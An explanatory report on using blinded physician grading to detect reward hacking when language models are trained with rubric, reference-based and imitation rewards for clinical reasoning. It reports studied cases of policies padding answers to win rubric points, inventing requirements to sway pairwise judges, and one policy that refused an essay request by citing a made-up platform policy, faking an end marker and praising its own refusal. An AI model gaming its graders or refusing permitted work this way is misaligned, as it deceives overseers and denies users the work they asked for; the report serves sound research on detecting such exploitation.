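# Held-out expert grading as a check on reward exploitation in reasoning models

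## Rewards for reasoning that no program can check, and the expert check on them

In held-out expert grading, experts such as physicians or lawyers grade samples of a language model's answers at intervals during training to check what the model is learning. Their grades never enter the score that the training maximizes. The check matters most in medicine, law and the parts of science where that score can only be a proxy for good work, because a model can learn to raise the score without getting better at the work.

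The training data behind *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) includes an open clinical question about a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg who has severe metabolic acidosis. His blood is far too acidic, with a pH of 7.05 and a base deficit of 40 mEq/L, and the question asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast causes other complications. A good reply has to justify its dose, so a program that looked only for "150" would miss most of what makes a reply good or bad.

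### How the training works

In reinforcement learning the language model goes by the name of policy. It writes several answers to the same prompt, some scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the higher-scoring answers become more likely. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the answers within one group. If the rewards are $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

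$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The algorithm uses only each answer's score, so scoring errors carry over into the model. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the scoring procedure accepts, including wrong answers.

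In mathematics, a short program called a verifier can score responses. It separates the final answer from the reasoning, compares that answer with a known solution, and returns 1 or 0. Verifiers also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference. Policies can also game verifiers, and *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes outputs that pass the program while evading the reasoning it was meant to elicit. But these tasks still have a right answer, so a better program can check responses more accurately.

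*Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* points out that treatment, unlike diagnosis, depends on what the patient prefers and what the hospital has in stock, as well as on monitoring and adjustment afterwards. *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis*, drawing on work by David Cook and colleagues, adds that it is sometimes very difficult to call a therapeutic decision "correct" or "best". Two competent physicians may write different plans for the same patient, and a string comparison cannot determine which is better.

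### Three substitutes for a verifier

The most direct substitute is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria against which one answer is scored. The rubric for the bicarbonate question has seven items. Applying the formula correctly has a weight of 5, and so does recommending about 150 mEq over four hours. Explaining why the first correction is only partial has a weight of 4, showing the calculation 3, using the patient's data accurately 3, and interpreting the base deficit 2. The last item has a weight of −1 and applies to answers that do not mention the risks of overcorrection. An automated judge, which is another language model, decides for each item whether it holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn those decisions into a number between 0 and 1 like this:

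$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise. An answer that applies the formula, gives the right dose and uses the patient's data, but meets no other criterion, earns 13 of 23 points, or 0.57. Exact-match checking is a special case in which the rubric has one item.

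Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on about 20,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini served as judge. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10 worked somewhat better than the weighted sum. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, the best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a policy trained on ratings the judge gave without a rubric. Expert knowledge in the rubric helped. On a HealthBench subset, training with rubrics written from a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without one. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but GPT-4o-mini, which had also supplied the reward, applied them, so the result cannot rule out that the policy partly learned what this judge wrongly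 accepts.

A policy can exploit a rubric by padding its answers. If the answer that scored 0.57 also included a line of arithmetic, a remark on the base deficit and a stock warning about overcorrection, it would earn 19 of 23 points, or 0.83. Some of these additions may help a reader, but they don't change what the patient receives. Rubrics are vulnerable to padding because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong. In a sample of nearly 13,000 rubric items, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, and only 8.6% went to checking correctness or keeping unwanted content out.

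A reference-based reward needs only an answer written by an expert or a stronger model, not a list. In one version, an automated judge compares the policy's answer with the reference and rates it from 1 to 10. Other versions use no judge. The policy writes out its reasoning, and the training code measures the probability the policy then assigns to the reference answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes a form that uses the log-probability, $\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z)$, where $q$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning and $a^*$ the expert's answer. *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The idea is that sound reasoning makes the right answer more likely. For example, if the reasoning has established that 780 mEq is the full deficit and that a fraction of it is safer, "150 mEq"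 becomes a more likely continuation.

These rewards are weak because they measure the probability of particular words. Gupta and Joshi report that the rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases, and they should also give too much credit to flawed reasoning that uses the expected wording. The policy has no access to the reference while it reasons, but over thousands of prompts it can learn how such references are usually worded. Reasoning that repeats their stock phrases ("a prudent approach", "safe clinical guidelines") would make those phrases more probable whether or not the clinical argument is sound. This is an inference from how the reward works, and there are no measured cases to confirm it.

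Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from examples of expert work and infers a reward under which that work would score well. Cai and colleagues train one language model to play two roles, a policy and a critic. The policy reasons and answers questions. The critic receives each question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and either picks which is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns 1 for a correct pick. The policy earns 1 when the critic picks its answer, 0 when the critic picks the expert's, and a set fraction for a tie. Both keep learning, so the critic's standard changes as the policy improves.

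On a number puzzle, the resulting policy reached 54.4% accuracy, close to the 57.7% of a policy trained with a true verifier. The gap was wider on harder mathematics, where the largest model they trained reached 57.5%, compared with 66.2% when trained with a verifier. They also tested the method on poetry, with GPT-5 as the evaluator, but not on clinical tasks.

Such a policy could earn reward by sounding like an expert. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) reward the policy with a separate judge's estimate of how likely an answer is to have come from the reference set. They warn that the judge may tell reference answers from the policy's own by length, formatting or word choice, and that the policy will then learn to copy these. They argue that once the policy matches those features, the judge has to find something deeper. With capable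 judges and enough training, their method matched training with a verifier on multiplication and chemical formulas. Those answers leave little room for style, unlike a treatment plan, where a policy might pick up a good physician's hedges and orderly differential diagnosis well before it learns to dose a drug. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which pairs a similar judge with a verifier, lists as a limitation that the features available to the judge strongly influence which attributes the policy learns to match.

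### Reward exploitation, judge error and rubric gap

Padding, echoing and imitation of this sort are forms of reward exploitation: a rise in the training reward that does not come with the quality it stands for. Much of the literature calls it reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum,

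$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

in which $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality people want, $B$ is whatever the judge's biases add (a taste for long answers, say, or for answers that praise themselves) and $\epsilon$ is noise. On their definition, hacking occurs when the expected value of $B$ rises during training while that of $r_{\text{true}}$ stalls or falls. That is a little strict. Mahmoud and colleagues observe that real improvement and growing exploitation go on at the same time, so part of a rising curve can be earned and part not. Either way the difficulty is the same: the training log records $J$, and outside an artificial set-up nobody observes $r_{\text{true}}$.

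Unearned reward under a rubric has two sources, and each needs a different fix. One is judge error, in which the automated judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. Suppose the policy writes that the patient should have 150 mEq over four hours and then a repeat blood gas. The rubric gives 4 points for explaining why the correction is only partial. The answer does not explain this, but the judge infers the usual reason and awards the points. Mahmoud and colleagues class this error as treating implicit content as explicit. They found two other recurring types, which are crediting a compound criterion when the answer meets only part of it and accepting a related topic in place of the precise claim.

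A rubric gap is a different problem, in which the judge applies every criterion correctly but the criteria leave out something that matters to quality. None of the seven items for the bicarbonate question covers the cause of the acidosis or mentions potassium, which bicarbonate lowers. An answer could earn all 23 points and still endanger a patient whose potassium was already low. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the exploitation of rubrics as a kind of overfitting, because a rubric is a single estimate of what quality is and the policy fits that estimate.

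Gupta and Joshi insist on separating the two because a better judge fixes only judge error. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both problems in medical and scientific training runs, using three leading language models as their outside reference. They concede that these models may share blind spots with the judges they were used to check, and that risk is a good part of the case for asking people.

### The grading loop

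*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures exploitation as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal independent of the training judge and the rubrics. In held-out expert grading, human experts provide that signal. One round for the clinical policy would run as follows.

1. The developer freezes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy at one point in training.
2. The evaluators draw clinical questions on which the policy has not trained.
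3. The checkpoint answers them, and so does a baseline, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning.
4. The evaluators remove whatever shows which model wrote which answer, and shuffle the order.
5. Physicians grade the answers. Each of them is a grader, and together they form the expert panel.
6. The evaluators add the result to those from earlier checkpoints and compare the trend with that of the training reward.
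7. The developer lets training continue, stops it, or repairs the reward.

Graders compare answers with a baseline because their standards can become stricter or more lenient from month to month. A comparison with the same fixed model is less sensitive to this change than a score out of ten alone.

Suppose that at three successive checkpoints the training reward is 0.55, 0.70 and 0.82, and the physicians prefer the policy's answer to the baseline's in 50%, 64% and 57% of cases. Both measures rise up to the second checkpoint, but then the reward keeps rising while the physicians' preference for the policy falls. If that fall is larger than chance would explain, the second checkpoint is probably a better model than the third, despite its lower reward. The physicians' comments can then help the developer find the fault. If they say that the answers fail criteria for which the judge gave credit,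 the developer needs a better judge. If the answers meet the criteria and are still poor, the rubric needs work. Adding the physicians' grades to the reward would remove this outside check, because the policy would then be optimizing against the physicians too.

*ResidencyRL* (2026) provides a real example of the grading step. Clinicians compared a clinically trained model with its baseline, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in a blinded side-by-side evaluation on 97 cases. The loop repeats this kind of comparison during the run because a single comparison cannot show when the grades and the reward began to diverge.

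The following sections cover the decisions that each step leaves open. The first is what the experts should judge, because a physician who fills in the same rubric as the automated judge may miss the same gaps. Next come how expert grades can influence training even when nobody adds them to the reward, and then how often to grade and how many outputs. Blinding has its own section because a model's style can identify it even after the labels are removed. The discussion of the expert panel covers how far experts agree, what a judgment costs, and how automated judges can extend a small number of human grades. The report then turns to studies in which blinded experts graded a trained policy, followed by the flaws experts miss, which evaluators can estimate by planting outputs with known flaws among the real ones. The last section discusses what expert grading can and cannot establish.

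## What the experts are asked to judge

An answer to the bicarbonate question can earn all 23 points while ignoring the patient's low potassium. A physician grading with the rubric will give it full marks, as the automated judge did, but one who sees only the question and the answer, and has to say whether the advice is good, has a fair chance of objecting. The rubric helps when the judge has credited an explanation that the answer never gives, because the physician can point to the exact item. Without the rubric, the physician may mark the answer down, but the developer cannot tell from a low grade that the judge misread a criterion.

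The question graders are asked determines which kinds of exploitation the check can detect. Rubric-bound grading, in which graders apply the training rubric, can expose judge error but not a rubric gap. Rubric-free grading, in which they judge the whole answer without seeing the rubric, can expose both but doesn't show which criterion failed. Mahmoud and colleagues report trained policies that did better on one kind of question and worse on another, as does *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). Both studies are good evidence that the question matters, but weaker evidence of how physicians would answer it, because automated judges did the scoring.

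### Grading with the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain they ran the training twice, changing only the judge that supplied the reward from a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) to a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics without influencing the reward, as held-out experts would.

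On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its errors were crediting criteria that the panel rejected, and in science these made up about one in five of its verdicts.

To see whether the policy was learning to use such errors, they measured how much of its newly earned credit was undeserved. They call this the exploitation rate. In simplified notation, the rate at checkpoint $t$ is

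$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in J} w_c}{\sum_{c \in N} w_c}$$

Here $c$ is one criterion in the rubric of one test prompt, and $w_c$ is its weight. $N$ is the set of criteria that the training judge credits at checkpoint $t$ but did not credit at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. $J$ is the subset of $N$ that all three reference judges find unmet. The denominator is the total weight of the criteria in $N$, and the numerator is the total weight of those in $J$.

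Suppose that between two checkpoints the training judge starts to credit the bicarbonate answer for showing the calculation (3 points), interpreting the base deficit (2) and explaining why the correction is partial (4). If the panel unanimously rejects only the credit for the explanation, the exploitation rate for this prompt is 4/9, or 44%.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, no reference judge would have given nearly two thirds of the new credit. The rise is better evidence of exploitation than the level, because a criterion that flips from unmet to met is often borderline, and an error-prone judge will give some false new credit even when the policy exploits nothing. This probably explains why the rate started so high in science, where GPT-4o-mini made more errors to begin with.

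Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The policy trained under the weak judge also did worse on HealthBench, which was not used in training. Its score peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, when the policy trained under the strong judge scored 31.6%.

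The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds because a credit counts as wrong only when every panel member rejects it. This assumes that the unanimous rejections are correct. To check, they compared the panel with medical and science experts who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each domain as pass or fail. On macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies failures, the unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, only modestly above GPT-4o-mini's 76.3 and 74.5. The answers in this comparison also came from GPT-4 models, not from a policy that hundreds of training steps had pushed toward answers that judges wrongly accept.

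Physicians could replace the panel in the formula, and $J$ would then record their rejections. But the medical rubrics averaged about 26 criteria, so 300 answers would require about 7,800 decisions at every checkpoint. It makes more sense to show physicians only newly credited criteria, mixed with enough others that they do not assume every criterion is suspect. They would also need instructions to apply each criterion as worded, because a physician who dislikes an answer may be tempted to fail it on a criterion it meets, which would make a rubric gap look like judge error.

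### Grading without the rubric

The strong judge kept exploitation low and steady. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy trained under it with the base model on 500 medical prompts. The reference panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it judged the same answers without the rubric.

The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The overall grade dropped by about a point. The answers had nearly tripled in length. Of the types of rubric item, the policy improved most on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, going from meeting 26% of their weight to 60%.

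The term "rubric-free" slightly understates how much guidance the judges had. They had no list of facts for the particular case, but their instructions told them to count false claims and to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. That nearly describes the trained policy's typical fault, so the wording may account for part of the margin. The effect was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall grade fell by only 0.24. Physicians might well prefer the base model less often than these judges did.

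*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows a similar reversal with different judges and a different policy, Qwen3-4B. The policy was trained on medical rubrics, with the usual reward that adds up rubric points. Its rubric coverage, meaning its score on the HealthBench criteria specific to each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is the score on separate HealthBench criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When the user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

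DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied both sets of criteria to the same answers, so the difference comes from the criteria, not the judge. Held-out criteria of this kind are a useful compromise because experts write them once and an automated judge can apply them at every checkpoint. However, they can reveal only the faults the experts thought of.

The two studies disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that list what to include and say little about what to avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. In a test on 300 clinical cases, naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

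Summing the criteria is clearly part of the problem. The trained policy scored 26.0 for appropriateness when the reward summed the criteria. It scored 34.9 when the reward grouped the same, identically worded criteria and counted a group only if all its criteria were met, and 36.7 when the judge read the whole checklist and gave one score. Cutting the answers' length by 42% made almost no difference. But the untrained model scored 54.1, so changing how the reward combined the criteria recovered well under half of the loss. Missing criteria may explain much of the rest.

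A physician who grades only against the rubric would find nothing wrong in either case, because the judge's verdict on each criterion is correct. But one case needs new criteria and the other needs the existing ones regrouped, and the developer needs the physician's comments to choose between these fixes. A comment such as "Nobody checked the potassium" suggests a missing criterion, while "The dose is right, but it comes after a page on the causes of acidosis" suggests that the model is being rewarded for filler.

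### Why a stronger automated judge is not enough

If frontier models can tell without a rubric that answers have become worse, it is fair to ask why anyone should pay physicians.

A stronger judge doesn't help if it works from the same rubric. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one clinical error into each of a set of medical answers written by OpenAI's o3 model, leaving the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. They then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric and counted how often the original won, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 1 would mean the original always won, and 0.5 is chance. HealthBench's rubrics scored 0.599, and those of HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark with far fewer criteria per question, scored near chance. Ties were the most common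 result, and remained so when two other models graded the HealthBench pairs.

A rubric catches an error only if some criterion mentions the fact that the error changes. The bicarbonate rubric would catch 1,500 mEq in place of 150, because one of its items names the dose, but no item would apply if the answer also recommended a potassium supplement at ten times the safe amount. Farrow and colleagues found that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected worst. Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, examined 117 of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment. They agreed especially strongly about dose and threshold errors. These judgments show how serious the errors were, but not whether a physician reading only the altered answer would notice them.

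An automated check that searches for evidence on each claim can catch some errors that the rubric misses. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, such a check flagged roughly three quarters of the inserted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Farrow and colleagues could not tell whether those claims were real mistakes or false alarms without an independent review, which a physician could provide.

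Removing the rubric creates a different risk, that the policy learns what persuades judges in general. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this on general requests, not clinical ones. They used GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the medical runs above, as their standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, trained policies against those judges, and then had GPT-OSS-120B grade the policies.

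Training with small judges that gave a score straight away failed in the familiar way, as the training reward rose to its maximum while grades from the larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell. Giving these judges written rubrics brought their scores closer to the larger model's on a fixed set of answers but did not prevent the failure. Small judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the policies trained with them earned rising grades from both the judges and GPT-OSS-120B.

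Then Liu and colleagues read the outputs. When asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B refused the request. It cited a made-up platform policy, inserted a false marker for the end of the response, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern. GPT-OSS-120B kept rewarding such outputs even after they rewrote its instructions to describe the trick.

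The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, this small policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Policies built on two other base models did not do as well, and newer judges may recognize this particular trick. Still, the result shows that a second judge's agreement can be weak evidence of quality, at least when both judges come from the same company, as GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 do. Anyone who opened one of these files would have seen that the essay was missing, which is a reason to have people read the outputs, whether or not they are experts. Experts become necessary when the fault is less obvious, though they also have blind spots.

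Strong judges can also disagree. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a blind test in which two models compared science answers from the trained and untrained policies without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained policy's answer in 90.3% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in 1.2%. A developer who had run only one of these judges would have been confident in either result. Someone who knows what the answers are for has to decide which judge is more accurate.

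### Choosing the format

Evaluators who hide the rubric from graders still have to decide how graders should record their judgments. Most of the evidence on this also comes from automated judges, and physicians may behave differently.

The grading loop uses a fixed baseline because comparing two answers is easier to keep consistent over months than scoring one. But a preference only ranks the answers, so if the policy's answer and the baseline's both omit potassium, the physician picks the less bad one and that answer is recorded as a win. In a comparison, one answer can also change the standard for judging the other. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy with a pairwise judge, its outputs restated the user's request with extra requirements and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as what the user had wanted. A physician would probably recognize a fake requirement,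 but an answer that lists nine causes of acidosis may still make a sound answer with three look incomplete. Evaluators can guard against both problems by asking for a separate safety judgment on each answer as well as a preference.

A single overall grade lets the grader weigh everything, including faults that no form anticipates, but it doesn't show how the grader traded one quality against another. In the science comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answer in 262 of 300 pairs. When the same judge checked those preferred answers for needless or repeated material, at most 1% passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. Its overall grades favored the trained policy's answers for their extra completeness despite the padding. A developer might give more weight to focus, but can do so only if the form records completeness and focus separately.

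Four or five general dimensions are enough, since too many would turn the form into another rubric with its own gaps. Evaluators should give the overall grade first, so that the dimensions don't influence it, and should not compute it as an average. Mahmoud and colleagues let their judges set it freely, which is right for medicine, where one dangerous dose can outweigh every other merit. Their scales are worth copying because they tie scores to things evaluators can count. For factual correctness, 7 means no detectable errors, 5 means one or two minor errors, and 1 means five or more false claims.

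Whether graders should also see the policy's reasoning depends on what the reward was based on. The main grade should cover the final answer, because that is all the patient receives. Reasoning matters most under reference-based and demonstration-derived rewards, where a policy may learn an expert's phrasing without learning why the answer is right. It could then give the correct 150 mEq here and a wrong dose for the next patient. But fluent reasoning can also sway a grader, much as the invented self-assessments swayed GPT-OSS-120B. It is safer for physicians to submit their grade for the answer before they open the reasoning.

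Written reasons are the main way to work out what to fix after a bad grade, although they take time and a grader may rationalize. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into a few recurring mistakes only because the training judge and the panel had both explained their verdicts. For physicians, one sentence and a copied passage are usually enough. If that is too much for every answer, evaluators can require it whenever the grader reports possible harm or gives a rating below some cutoff. The rule should depend only on the physician's own grades. If evaluators required reasons whenever the training reward was high, graders would soon learn which answers the judge had scored highly.

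### A grading form for the bicarbonate case

For the bicarbonate question, a form like the following would cover judge error, rubric gaps and faulty reasoning. In the first part, the physician sees the patient's details and two answers labeled A and B.

1. Which answer would you rather a colleague followed for this patient: A, B, or no difference?
2. For each answer, could following it harm the patient: no, possibly or probably? If so, copy the passage or name what is missing.
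3. Rate each answer from 1 to 7 for medical correctness, fit to this patient, coverage of what matters, and focus.
4. In one sentence, what decided your answer to question 1?

After the physician submits these, the form shows the reasoning behind each answer.

5. Does the reasoning support the recommended dose: yes, in part or no?

The last part goes to different physicians, who receive the policy's answer and the seven rubric items.

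6. Does the answer meet each item as worded? If it does, copy the passage that meets it.

Question 6 needs separate graders because a physician who has seen a few training rubrics will start to look for the same things when grading without one, and the same people will grade again at the next checkpoint. Asking graders for the passage helps keep them from crediting an explanation that the answer only implies, as the automated judge tends to do.

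The evaluators then compare the two groups' results over many cases. In the table, "better" and "worse" are relative to the baseline model, and the training reward has risen in every row.

| Physicians without the rubric | Physicians with the rubric | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Confirm the judge's credits | The reward is tracking quality on these cases | Continue training |
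| Better | Reject many credits | Real improvement and judge error together | Fix the judge before the errors spread |
| No better, or worse | Reject many credits | Judge error, possibly with a rubric gap as well | Fix the judge, then grade again |
| No better, or worse | Confirm the judge's credits | A rubric gap, or a sum that pays for filler | Read the comments, then add or regroup criteria |
| Better, but the reasoning does not support the answers | Confirm the judge's credits | Right answers for the wrong reasons | Test on cases where the usual answer is wrong |

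The answer that scored 23 of 23 left out potassium. If most physicians in the first group prefer the baseline and write that giving bicarbonate could lower this patient's potassium further, while the second group confirms all seven items, the case belongs in the fourth row. The developer should add a criterion on potassium and look for similar omissions in other rubrics. If the second group instead finds no passage explaining why the correction is partial, the judge wrongly awarded 4 points, and the true rubric score is 19. The same answer can have both problems. The developer would then have to fix the judge and the rubric, since a more accurate judge would still give 19 points to an answer that could harm the patient.

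## Keeping expert grades out of training

Suppose a physician's comment leads the developer to add a criterion on potassium to the bicarbonate rubric. The check has worked, but the physician's judgment is now part of the reward, because the next policy will earn points for mentioning potassium. If the same physician then gives the new answer a high grade, the grade shows that the policy learned to meet the criterion, but it is little evidence that the policy's advice is safer in general.

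An expert grade is held out from a training decision if the developer would have made the same decision whatever the grade had been. A developer who keeps grades out of the reward may still use them to choose which checkpoint to keep, and each decision the grades influence makes a good grade weaker evidence against reward exploitation.

### How expert judgment gets into training

Training on expert grades is the most obvious way to leak them. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had contractors compare answers, trained a reward model to predict their choices, and trained the policy to raise the predicted score. Those contractors could therefore no longer serve as an independent check. OpenAI also hired a separate group of labelers who produced none of the training data, though they came from the same vendors.

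Developers can also use expert grades to choose a checkpoint or a training setting, such as the learning rate. The grades don't enter the reward, but the choice still moves the model toward what the graders prefer. Written comments have a stronger effect, because developers can copy a comment such as "nobody checked the potassium" into the training rubric almost word for word.

Test questions can recur in training, too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. Although users can ask anything, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. In an experiment with otherwise identical training, a model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of Arena questions, while a model that took 70% of its training data from the Arena won 49.9%.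 The second model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, so the gain might have been different with human voters. A developer can also benefit without training on the test questions themselves. For example, a developer who knows that a third of the physicians' cases concern acid–base disorders may be tempted to add more cases of that kind to the training data.

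The least visible leak occurs without any grades entering training, when the physician who wrote the training rubric also grades the held-out answers. A physician who left potassium out of the rubric may overlook it again when grading. The policy may also have learned that physician's habits of phrasing and emphasis. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found that language models do learn such habits. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, they tested a model on questions from people who had written none of its training examples. In all five tests, accuracy was lower than on a random split of the same size, by up to 23 points. Because those questions might have been harder, they also ran a related test on the most productive writers, moving a small share of each writer's questions into the training set. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, so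 much of the problem was unfamiliarity with the writer. The effect was weak on another, much larger dataset.

*What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) supports the same conclusion, with accuracy falling in nine of ten similar tests on questions about videos. Both studies concern people who write questions, so applying them to physicians who grade answers is an inference, though not a large one. A policy trained on one physician's demonstrations could easily learn what that physician likes to read.

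Hiding the rubric from graders doesn't remove their dependence on the reference answer. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a policy trained on a rubric distilled from subject experts. Two automated judges then scored the policy without seeing the rubric, but they did see a reference answer. If a reference omits potassium, a judge that relies on it may well miss the same omission in the policy's answer. Rubrics written from references have the same weakness. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their rubrics depends on the quality of the references.

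### Choosing a checkpoint is optimization

Suppose a run produces ten checkpoints that are all as good as the baseline, and physicians compare each with the baseline on 100 fresh questions. The true preference rate is 50% for every checkpoint, and each measured rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100}$, or 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top checkpoint can be expected to score about 57.7% by chance alone. If the developer reports that score, readers will wrongly conclude that the model improved.

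Using the same questions at every checkpoint reduces the bias, because an easy set of questions then helps all ten. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected lead falls to about 5.4 points. If the checkpoints really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. For example, if their true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the standard error is also 5 points, about half of the winner's lead over the average checkpoint should remain in a second grading. Choosing by expert grade is then still better than choosing at random, but it is a mistake to use the same grades to measure how good the chosen checkpoint is.

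A small experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows how easily a chance difference in scores can look like a difference in quality. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to the Arena without telling the organizers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlapped, but a developer free to publish only the better score would have gained 17 points without improving the model. Meta had 27 private variants on the site before it released Llama 4.

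In one example from rubric-based training, *Autorubric* (2026) reports that a policy's mean rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 on about 80 validation prompts, and discloses that the same prompts were used to select the checkpoint. The reported effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017. If the selected checkpoint was the highest-scoring of five equally good ones with independent errors, luck alone would add about 0.02, half of the reported gain. The true share is probably smaller, since the checkpoints all answered the same prompts, but measuring it would require fresh prompts.

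Regrading the winning checkpoint on new questions corrects for lucky grades but not for the graders' biases. If physicians overrate answers that sound like a senior colleague, the winner will probably sound more senior than the other checkpoints, and the same physicians will overrate it again. This selection pressure is weak, because a choice among ten checkpoints conveys at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.3, bits about the grades, whereas a reward shapes the policy at every training step.

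### How to reuse a holdout

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem. A holdout is data that an analyst sets aside to test a finished model. If the analyst keeps changing the model in response to test results, the model gradually overfits the holdout. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) reduce this overfitting by limiting what each test reveals.

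Their algorithm, Thresholdout, starts from an estimate that the analyst already has, $a$, and compares it with the result on the holdout, $h$. It replies

$$\text{reply} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } |h - a| \le T + \text{noise} \\ h + \text{noise} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is a fixed tolerance. When the two results are close, the analyst learns only that the estimate holds up. When they are far apart, the analyst gets a blurred version of the holdout result and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. The algorithm stops replying when the budget is gone. The random noise keeps the analyst from working out individual holdout results from a series of replies.

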